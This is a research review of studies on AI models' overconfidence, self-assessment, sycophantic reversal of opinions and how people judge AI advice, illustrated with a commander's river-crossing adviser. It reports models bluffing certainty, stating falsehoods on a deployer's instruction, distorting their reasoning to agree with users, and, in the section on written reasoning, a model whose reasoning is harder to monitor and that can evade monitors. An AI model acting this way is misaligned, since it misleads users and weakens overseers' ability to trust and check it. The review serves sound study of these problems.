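Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better as they work. Using 499 software repairs, they asked ten models for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

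Kaddour and colleagues asked each model to review a finished repair that the same model had produced. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini's figures were 77% and 22%, and Claude's were 61% and 27%. The AUROC of these reviews ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. Forecasts made before the work scored higher for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, but the sample was too small for the differences to be significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. If so, a detailed crossing plan may make the adviser more confident without making it a better judge of the plan.

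Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered its confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell almost equally on good and bad repairs, so the instruction worked much like subtracting a fixed number of points. A formula fitted to past results corrected that model's overall confidence far better than the instruction did. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell further on the bad repairs, which would be more useful, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

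Before starting work, all three models gave the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. This is worrying for anyone seeking a second opinion because it illustrates Goldman's concern that a novice will mistake a shared bias for corroboration.

### Ratings of skill, effort and ability

The commander could also ask the adviser how good it is at this kind of problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models. Before predicting outcomes such as flight delays or a patient's diabetes from rows of data, each model read a description of the task and either rated its own skill, from 1 to 5 or between 0 and 1, or predicted its own AUC. For the three weaker models, these ratings had little or no relation to performance. GPT-4o's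 ratings were somewhat informative. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the weaker models' failure may not carry over. The study also found a better guide to performance than self-ratings.

Models whose predicted risks varied more from person to person usually predicted better. For GPT-4o, this spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance between datasets. A staff could try a similar test by giving an adviser fifty varied old plans and asking how likely each was to succeed. If it rates nearly all of them as 85% likely, the staff has a reason to doubt it, even without knowing how any of the plans turned out. A wide spread doesn't guarantee good predictions, however, and the study found clear exceptions.

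Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested whether other self-ratings predict a model's failures better than its confidence does. They had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability, their self-esteem, how much effort the task took and how pleasant the task was. Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort was most informative on tasks that needed reasoning, and ability and confidence were most informative on tasks that needed recall. Using the best single rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points out of 100 on average. That may overstate the benefit somewhat, since a user has to pick a rating before knowing which will work best.

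Self-esteem and pleasantness added almost nothing on their own, so an adviser's high opinion of itself is little evidence that it is right. It may be worth asking the adviser how much effort the crossing problem took. The study included models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced.

### What a true "best in the field" leaves out

Even if an adviser truthfully claims to be the best, that claim may be a poor guide to whether its advice on a particular decision is right, because the best adviser can still fail most of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex was the most successful of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and it failed on 65% of tasks.

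An average also hides differences between cases. An adviser that is right on 90% of routine daylight crossings and 50% of night crossings in flood could have an excellent overall record if most of its cases were routine. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues found large differences even within one subject. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between tasks on the same dataset and 19% was between datasets. Some tasks are harder for any method, and after adjusting for that, the dataset accounted for 53% of the variation. An adviser can therefore be good at a subject, but whether its answer to a user's question is right also depends on how hard that question is.

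Whether a model is the best also depends on the measure used. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the smartest and best aligned in the world and gives its score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. A near-perfect score on puzzles doesn't show how well a model would judge a river crossing, and a model that leads on one measure can trail on another. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex completed more repairs than Claude Opus 4.5 but was more overconfident when it reviewed the finished ones.

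A test can also give a wrong score if the tester sets it up badly. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's scores on the HealthBench evaluations because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It reported the change in the changelog of Astra's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests.

### Recent system cards

System cards also contain some of the newest evidence on candour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". This is close to private doubt, and differs from the honest overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues inferred. Anthropic also found that Opus 5, which already has a successor, made up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall.

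A model that attempts more questions can give more correct answers but become less reliable. In an invented example with 100 questions, an older model answers 50 correctly and 15 wrongly, and says it is unsure about the other 35. A newer model answers 60 correctly and 26 wrongly, and says it is unsure about 14. Of the answers they give, 23% of the older model's are wrong, compared with 30% of the newer model's. In September 2026, Anthropic described a similar shift in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's.

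Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed a deployer's instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm. A vendor's instruction to claim to be the most accurate planner in the field could well qualify. Honesty has not improved steadily from one release to the next. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to its system card.

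Developers ran these tests on their own products, so the results deserve some caution. But a developer has little to gain by admitting that its new model bluffs, so such an admission is better evidence than the developer's praise for the model.

### Training models to admit uncertainty and failure

Instead of rewarding a model for answers that people approve of, a developer can reward it for forecasts that match what happened. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At each step the model stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. With Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for that forecast was

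1 − (c − Y)².

This reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of success. If the true chance is 30%, stating 90% instead of 30% lowers the average reward from 0.79 to 0.43.

On recorded attempts, the training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of that gain reflected how far along an attempt was, because position and length alone predicted the outcome quite well. After Hathidara controlled for both, the trained model still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained one was near chance. In live training on the household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without harming performance.

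The trained model mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An adviser trained this way might warn that it is weak on night crossings without being able to identify whether tonight's plan is a poor one. The method also needs many scored outcomes, which real river crossings can't provide.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit, when asked, that they gave a false answer. In one training example, a user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, then asks whether the model was telling the truth. The model learns to say yes if it answered "necrosis", which is correct, and no if it answered "apoptosis". This could help a commander who thinks to ask. But the training examples have known answers, and an adviser that can't tell whether its plan is sound can't report that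 the plan is flawed.

Later training can also make models less likely to admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that often admitted its failures. They trained 20 versions of it on arithmetic puzzles with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers resumed training from one saved midpoint and changed only the later random sampling, that share ranged from 11% to 88%.

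Penalising the models for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts made their admissions of failure more consistent. The smallest models then solved fewer puzzles, though somewhat larger ones solved slightly more. All the models were small by current standards, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, admitted failure only because it was prompted to. Large commercial models may be more stable. Still, a vendor that retrains its planner and finds its accuracy unchanged would have to test separately whether it admits its failures as often as before.

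## Tests of whether models change their opinion to suit the user

An adviser may have a fair idea of its own limits and still tell the commander something different. Researchers look for this private doubt in a model's answer to a neutral question, its written reasoning and its internal states, which are the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Anyone who can question a model can get its neutral answer, but a difference between that answer and the one it gives the user doesn't show whether the model hid its judgement or changed it. Written reasoning is easy to read but may not show how the model reached its answer. Nearly all customers of commercial systems lack access to the internal states, and researchers who have access can disagree about what the numbers mean.

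### Asking with and without the user's view

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, compared neutral answers with answers to an opinionated user on a large scale. Their method, Contrastive Anchor Probing, starts from 600 everyday topics with two defensible sides, 50 in each of 12 areas such as personal finance, health and the workplace. For each model and topic, it has four steps:

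1. The researchers ask whether the thing is good or bad 30 separate times, and the model must begin each reply with a verdict.
2. They keep the topic only if at least 80% of the replies (24 of 30) agree. The majority verdict is the model's "anchor".
3. In new conversations, the user states the opposite preference, with a phrase such as "I would like to try", but gives no argument or facts. The researchers again collect 30 replies.
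4. A second model classifies the replies, and each one that takes the user's side counts as a reversal.

Suppose a staff tries this on the river plan, and the adviser recommends waiting in 27 of 30 neutral conversations. The staff then starts 30 new conversations with "I would like to cross tonight", and 12 of the replies recommend crossing, a reversal rate of 40%. The 80% threshold excludes advisers with no settled view, since one that split 15 to 15 in neutral conversations could easily recommend crossing 12 times by chance. Even so, a few of this adviser's 12 recommendations to cross would probably have occurred anyway, because it recommended crossing in 10% of its neutral replies.

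The 17 models that Jiang and colleagues tested had firm views on about 95% of the topics. Reversal rates ran from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small model with freely available weights. All eight commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, reversed in at most 17.5% of replies. More capable models reversed less often, but this finding rests on the 12 models with scores on LMArena, a public leaderboard. The commercial models may also have had more training against sycophancy, and the effect of that training can't be separated from the effect of capability in this comparison.

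*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. The larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, how often models reversed varied widely by subject. They reversed in 39% of replies about education and 32% about relationships or the workplace, compared with 13% about health and 7% about the environment. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models yield when a topic sounds personal, because people are entitled to their own preferences. One objection to counting every reversal as sycophancy is that a stated preference can be relevant information. Whether an evening class is good for someone, for example, depends partly on whether they would enjoy it. The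 objection doesn't apply to the adviser at the river, because the commander's preference has no effect on the current. The highest rates may therefore be a poor guide to how often models reverse on questions like the crossing.

Counting reversals also misses changes in how strongly a model's wording supports a position, as *Pander Score* (2026) argues. An adviser might tell a neutral user "I strongly advise waiting" and tell the commander who hopes to cross "waiting is probably slightly safer". The adviser favours waiting both times, but the weaker wording makes the commander much more likely to cross.

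### Spotting a reversal from the reply alone

The commander sees only one of the two answers, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a reversal from the text of a reply, without the question or the neutral answer. They had told the models not to open with remarks about the user's preference, so the most obvious clues were missing.

The best of their standard detectors, a small language model trained on labelled replies, had an average AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.88 on replies from the Mistral models but 0.65 on OpenAI's and 0.60 on Google's. Two general-purpose language models, asked to judge the replies without that training, averaged 0.59 and 0.54, though both were small and a larger one might do better. On replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the study, all the detectors scored close to 0.5.

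As a hypothetical example, a detector with a score of about 0.70 might catch 65% of reversals and wrongly flag 35% of other replies. If 100 of 1,000 replies were reversals, it would flag 65 of them and miss 35. It would also flag 315 sound replies, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

Detectors trained on several families of models together worked better. The best one scored 0.87 on an open family it had not seen in training. One trained on all nine open models scored 0.79 on OpenAI's models. So the text does contain some trace of a reversal, but finding it took thousands of labelled replies, and a commander has only one reply to judge. Detection was also easier for models that reversed often, so an adviser that rarely changes its answer may be the hardest to catch when it does.

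### What written reasoning reveals

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal a doubt that the answer leaves out. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions with and without written reasoning. Some prompts were neutral, some included the user's suggestion, and some included a suggestion from an authority such as a Stanford professor.

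Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When Qwen 2.5 had answered a factual question correctly under the neutral prompt, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. The rate for OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 5% to 1%, but the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 8% to 17%. All six models are now old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

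When a model did give in, its reasoning could make the answer look better founded than it was. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported one answer, or none, before the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggested one. Less often, the models made calculation errors or invented facts that led to the suggested answer. On questions of judgement, they mostly listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks. For example, an adviser could defend the river crossing with true statements about surprise and speed without mentioning the current.

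Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, give two examples from medical questions. In one, Qwen3-8B correctly took the caramel smell of a newborn's nappies as a sign of maple syrup urine disease. After a hint that a board-certified physician favoured another answer, it wrote instead that the smell pointed to phenylketonuria, which fitted the physician's answer. In the other, Gemma 2 9B wrote the same correct reasoning with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted the reasoning. A careful reader could notice this contradiction without medical training, but would need some medical knowledge to catch the false claim about the smell.

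The style of a model's reasoning gives readers little help in judging whether a suggestion in the prompt swayed its answer. Feng and colleagues found that such suggestions hardly changed the reasoning's length, vocabulary, sentence structure or sentiment. Even when reasoning led a model away from a suggestion, the model seldom wrote that it had considered and rejected the suggestion.

Reading a model's reasoning may also be getting less useful. In September 2026, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models, meaning that someone reading Astra's written reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it had instructed the model to do so. It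 had seen no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These tests were not about sycophancy, but they suggest that a reassuring chain of thought deserves less weight when it comes from a newer model.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates which answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer. On neutral questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the correct answer in its middle and later layers. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19, and the model never developed a strong preference for the correct one. If the model had settled on the correct answer and then hidden it, that preference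 should have appeared in earlier layers.

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether agreement and praise have the same internal source. They averaged a model's internal state h over examples that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average over examples that didn't:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it).

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible states. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement had a similarity of 0.99 in the early layers. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer.

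Two behaviours can have different directions and still depend on each other, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also changed the model's state as it ran:

h′ = h + α·w,

where α sets the strength of the push. Pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model endorse more false claims but hardly affected praise or genuine agreement. Pushing along the direction for praise changed mostly praise. The pattern held in several open models.

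If a vendor trains its adviser to stop calling plans excellent, the adviser may therefore still recommend crossing without good grounds. It would then agree just as readily as before but sound more impartial. However, most of the evidence comes from tests on arithmetic and simple facts, and the praise in them was for the user ("You are fantastic"), whereas the commander's adviser praises the plan.

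The findings conflict on whether a model that gives in still represents the right answer internally. Vennemeyer and colleagues could use the middle layers to distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97, which suggests that some information about the right answer survives. Joswin and colleagues conclude that it does not. They trained classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal states on questions without a hint. On questions where the physician's wrong hint had changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the hinted answer had apparently replaced the correct one. But Joswin and colleagues' term "erasure" may be too strong, because classifiers trained only on questions without hints could miss a correct answer that the model now represents in another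 form.

### Does the user's rank matter?

Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions, with a user who always suggested a wrong answer. The models agreed with that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner made very little difference, with the rates for any one model staying within 4.4% of each other. This matters because, if models defer to rank, the most senior commanders would get the least independent advice.

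Joswin and colleagues got a very different result with three models of similar size. They attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Attributing it to the student had almost no effect on accuracy, but attributing it to the board-certified physician cut accuracy from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model.

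The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the expertise | The user, by their own account | A third person |
| Kind of expertise | Three levels of skill | Four ranks in one profession |
| Match with the question | Random | Medical ranks, medical questions |
| Position of the claim | Before the question | After the answer options |

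Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict to three of these differences. Their ranks carry institutional authority, the ranks fit the subject, and a model may give less weight to users' claims about themselves because anybody can make them. The difference in authority is less clear-cut than they suggest, since one of Wang and colleagues' advanced users is a professor of computer science. Neither experiment varied the differences one at a time.

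Other studies suggest that self-description is an important part of the explanation. Seo and colleagues had users claim or disclaim expertise in the question's own subject, and accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between the two groups. When the user instead reported that an expert in the area had given the wrong answer, accuracy was 16 points lower than when the prompt included no opinion. But models don't always ignore what users say about themselves. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), users challenged answers that models had already given, and the models generally yielded more often when the user claimed more expertise. For GPT-5.4, claimed expertise mattered mainly when the model was uncertain.

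The position of an expert's wrong claim in the prompt has only a small effect. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that five small models deferred to the claim more often when it came after the question instead of before it, by up to 9.9 percentage points. Having several experts agree had a larger effect, and in one arrangement a model adopted their wrong answer 96% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the expert's assertion contributed more to sycophantic answers than the credentials did. All the authorities they tested were distinguished experts, though, so this doesn't show that a student would have been as persuasive.

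Of the wordings Seo and colleagues tested, the one that lowered accuracy most was "We think the answer is X", followed by a question about what "we" thought. Accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%, although the wording had nothing to do with rank. Telling the model "I will be evaluating your response" made almost no difference. A human subordinate in Prendergast's theory would care a great deal about who was evaluating them, but a model's rewards came during training.

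If these results carry over to a headquarters, a commander's statement "I am a general" may affect the model's answer less than how the staff word the question. An aide might write that the general favours crossing and that three department heads agree, and call the plan "ours". That message combines a third person's authority, agreement among several people and a shared "we". None of these studies used officers or military questions, so the claim that models yield more to experienced commanders needs separate evidence.

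### Deference to anything in the context

A model may follow the commander's opinion, as it follows a scout's report, because both are information in its context (all the input it has when it answers). Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that using this information is generally useful, and that sycophancy on factual questions consists of giving the user's claim too much weight. Their account is compatible with an earlier study, also led by Shapira, of how training amplifies sycophancy, because that study concerns how models acquire the tendency rather than how it works when they answer.

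The tests used four recent models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Each test took a question the model had answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. The source of the claim varied. The models followed credible outside sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. They adopted a source's answer more often when they were told the source was more accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the outside source's.

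Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. BASIL, the method that separates ordinary updating from sycophancy, would count that difference as sycophancy. A model that weighed evidence impartially should not favor the user over an equally uninformed stranger, though a model built only to please users should not prefer a textbook to the user.

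Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. A subordinate who privately thought the crossing foolish would presumably give a different answer once the commander had left the room. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer, but in both conditions they also told the models that only factual correctness would count. That instruction may have reduced the incentive to please the user, and ordinary users rarely give it.

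In a test of the two Claude models where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks like the more independent adviser, but in resisting sycophancy it also rejected most good corrections. At the river, it might refuse to defer to the commander's hopes but also disregard the engineers' new measurement of the ford.

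An experiment on two small open models suggests that sycophancy and willingness to accept reliable corrections depend on some of the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In each model, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The experiment gave no consistent evidence that overly positive feedback on a user's work depends on the same weights, which fits the distinction between agreement and praise. The in-context account may therefore explain why the adviser recommends crossing, but not why it calls the plan excellent.

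This makes it less certain that the adviser is dishonest. Under the MASK benchmark's definitions, an adviser is lying if it consistently tells neutral users to wait but tells the commander to cross. But a person who abandons a sound view after hearing a confident colleague is credulous, and few people would call that lying. Comparing the adviser's answer with its neutral answer doesn't distinguish lying from credulity. The private-grader test and Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer results fit credulity better, at least on factual questions. When the adviser argues for waiting in its reasoning but concludes "cross", that looks more like concealment, though it could also be incoherence.

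If the commander presses the adviser for its real opinion, it might admit a doubt it has been concealing. But if it has adopted the commander's view, it no longer has a contrary opinion to report and would sincerely recommend crossing again.

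## Experiments on people judging an AI's competence and candour

Even researchers who can see a model's internal states disagree about whether it is hiding a doubt or no longer has one. A commander has only claims about the adviser's accuracy, the wording of its replies and some memory of how earlier advice turned out. Experimenters can vary each of these while knowing which advice was wrong, so they can measure how well people judge that advice. Their participants are mostly students or members of the public, who know less about most subjects than a commander knows about rivers but may be no worse at judging an AI system.

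### Claims of accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a model's advertised accuracy affects trust. They asked 1,994 people to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions from the model, whatever accuracy they had read about.

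The model's advertised accuracy affected both how often people switched to its prediction and how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. The advertised accuracy still had an effect after that, but a smaller one. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference, though Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes might.

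In a second experiment, the model's advertised accuracy still affected people's trust after they saw it get every case right, but had almost no effect after they saw it get only 55% right. In a third, the accuracy people observed affected their trust regardless of the advertised accuracy.

Seeing a model get 16 of 20 cases right is only weak evidence against an advertised accuracy of 90%. A model that is right 70% of the time has a 13% chance of getting exactly that score, and a model that is right 90% of the time has a 9% chance. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, so someone with good reason to believe the 90% should mostly go on believing it. Yin and colleagues' participants had good reason, because the figures were true and came from the people running the study. The adviser at the river vouches for itself, whereas the model in the experiment never described itself as an expert, so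 the results don't show whether people discount a boast more heavily than a measured figure.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to an accuracy figure without thinking much about what it means. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Stating the machine's accuracy increased their trust in its predictions even when the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance at telling honest from deceptive. Explaining the figure as a frequency (for example, right in 5 cases out of 10) almost removed this effect. A commander might therefore learn more from "wrong about 3 of the last 10 night crossings" than from "70% accurate".

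### Warnings about limitations

Developers can also tell users where a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps 418 British adults judge an AI system that classifies images of skin lesions. For each of 15 images, the system, which wasn't a chatbot, displayed a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the reliability of that prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

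The researchers gave five groups different introductions to the system. The first group saw no example predictions. The second saw only confident predictions, the third only unconfident ones, and the fourth one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, although the lesion was the same.

For each image, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus. The examples alone made no significant difference, whether or not the system was confident in them. The warning about distortions changed the case-by-case ratings relative to the group with no examples, but Ventura and colleagues describe the effect as inconsistent. The warning had no reliable effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

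People's judgement of the system didn't improve over the 15 cases either, perhaps because they never learned which predictions were right. Yin and colleagues' participants did adjust their trust after seeing the model's score halfway through. A commander who consults an adviser every day but seldom finds out whether its advice was sound is more like the people looking at skin lesions, and may become familiar with the system without getting better at judging it.

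Ventura and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about experience. The set of 15 images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, far more than the introduction did, so the researchers infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the system's actual performance, which would have varied between sets even if everybody had answered "70%" to everything. The set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which fits the less optimistic reading that people's ratings responded little to the quality of the predictions.

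### What readers can tell from a reply

With a language model, the commander also has an explanation to read. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches the reader. They measured the model's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. Then they showed people the question and the model's explanation, without that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice exam questions, most of them too hard for the participants.

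The table compares how well the model's internal confidence and the readers' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of the readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

For a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the model's internal confidence would be higher for the right one about three times in four. Readers would pick the right one about six times in ten. The model's internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to its likely errors, but its ordinary explanations conveyed little of that information.

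Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The test may exaggerate this problem, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right and PaLM2 50%, so a reader who expected the models' usual performance would have been too optimistic. The models are also several generations old, and the gap between estimated and actual accuracy may differ for current ones.

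In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write replies that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length from a bare statement of about 9 words to an explanation of roughly 60 to 115 words. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. Five paragraphs on the crossing may therefore convince the commander more than one sentence would, without being better evidence.

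The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, and readers followed it anyway. So people understand expressions of doubt but can't easily tell whether an "I am sure" is warranted, which would benefit an adviser that conceals its uncertainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of a more candid adviser by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. There, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They had little knowledge to fall back on. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Candour about doubt is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a commander who can send engineers to look at the ford.

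### Confidence that carries over to the user

An adviser's confidence may also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 alone again, and reported their confidence each time. When working with the AI, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of those cases, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

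During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved toward the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone than it had been at the start. Most people started less confident than the AI and became more confident, but some who started more confident than the AI became less confident. People's accuracy didn't change. At first, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, but this relationship disappeared once they had worked with the AI.

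Everyone in the experiment saw the same AI. No comparison group worked alone throughout or saw a less confident system, so some of the shift could have come from practice or repeated questioning. Participants' confidence did change when the AI appeared, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation, but an experiment that varied the AI's confidence would be stronger evidence.

Half of the participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Their confidence also moved toward the AI's while they worked with it, but by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Among participants who did not get this feedback, the shift lasted. A commander rarely gets feedback that quickly, so confidence picked up from an AI could last longer.

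More self-confidence doesn't necessarily lead people to follow an AI more. When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy rejected more of its correct advice and accepted less of its wrong advice. Most of them were overconfident, which probably made them rely more on their own answers. A review by Koch (2026), *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence similarly tended to reject advice they should have taken.

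Advice can make people more confident even when it includes no confidence figure. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. In an experiment with 300 people, they randomly assigned some to receive AI-written advice, and those people became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

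In a companion experiment, 200 people could choose whether to ask for the advice. The researchers had removed one key planning step from each AI-written plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed important information, despite an on-screen reminder that such systems can make mistakes. Some extra confidence may have been reasonable, since the advice added detail. However, an adviser that describes a crossing in detail but leaves out the current could increase a commander's confidence in the same way.

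### Do people notice sycophancy?

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot agrees with their mistakes. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Before consulting a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, with the order and pairing varied between students. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

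Students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all the errors would have produced with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, but they spent much more of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic one. The corrective chatbot also weakened their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect on them.

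Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. With so few students, the true share who would notice such a difference could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to a half. Another 5 noticed something else, such as the formatting, and the remaining 12 noticed nothing. Neither knowledge of the subject nor experience with chatbots predicted who noticed.

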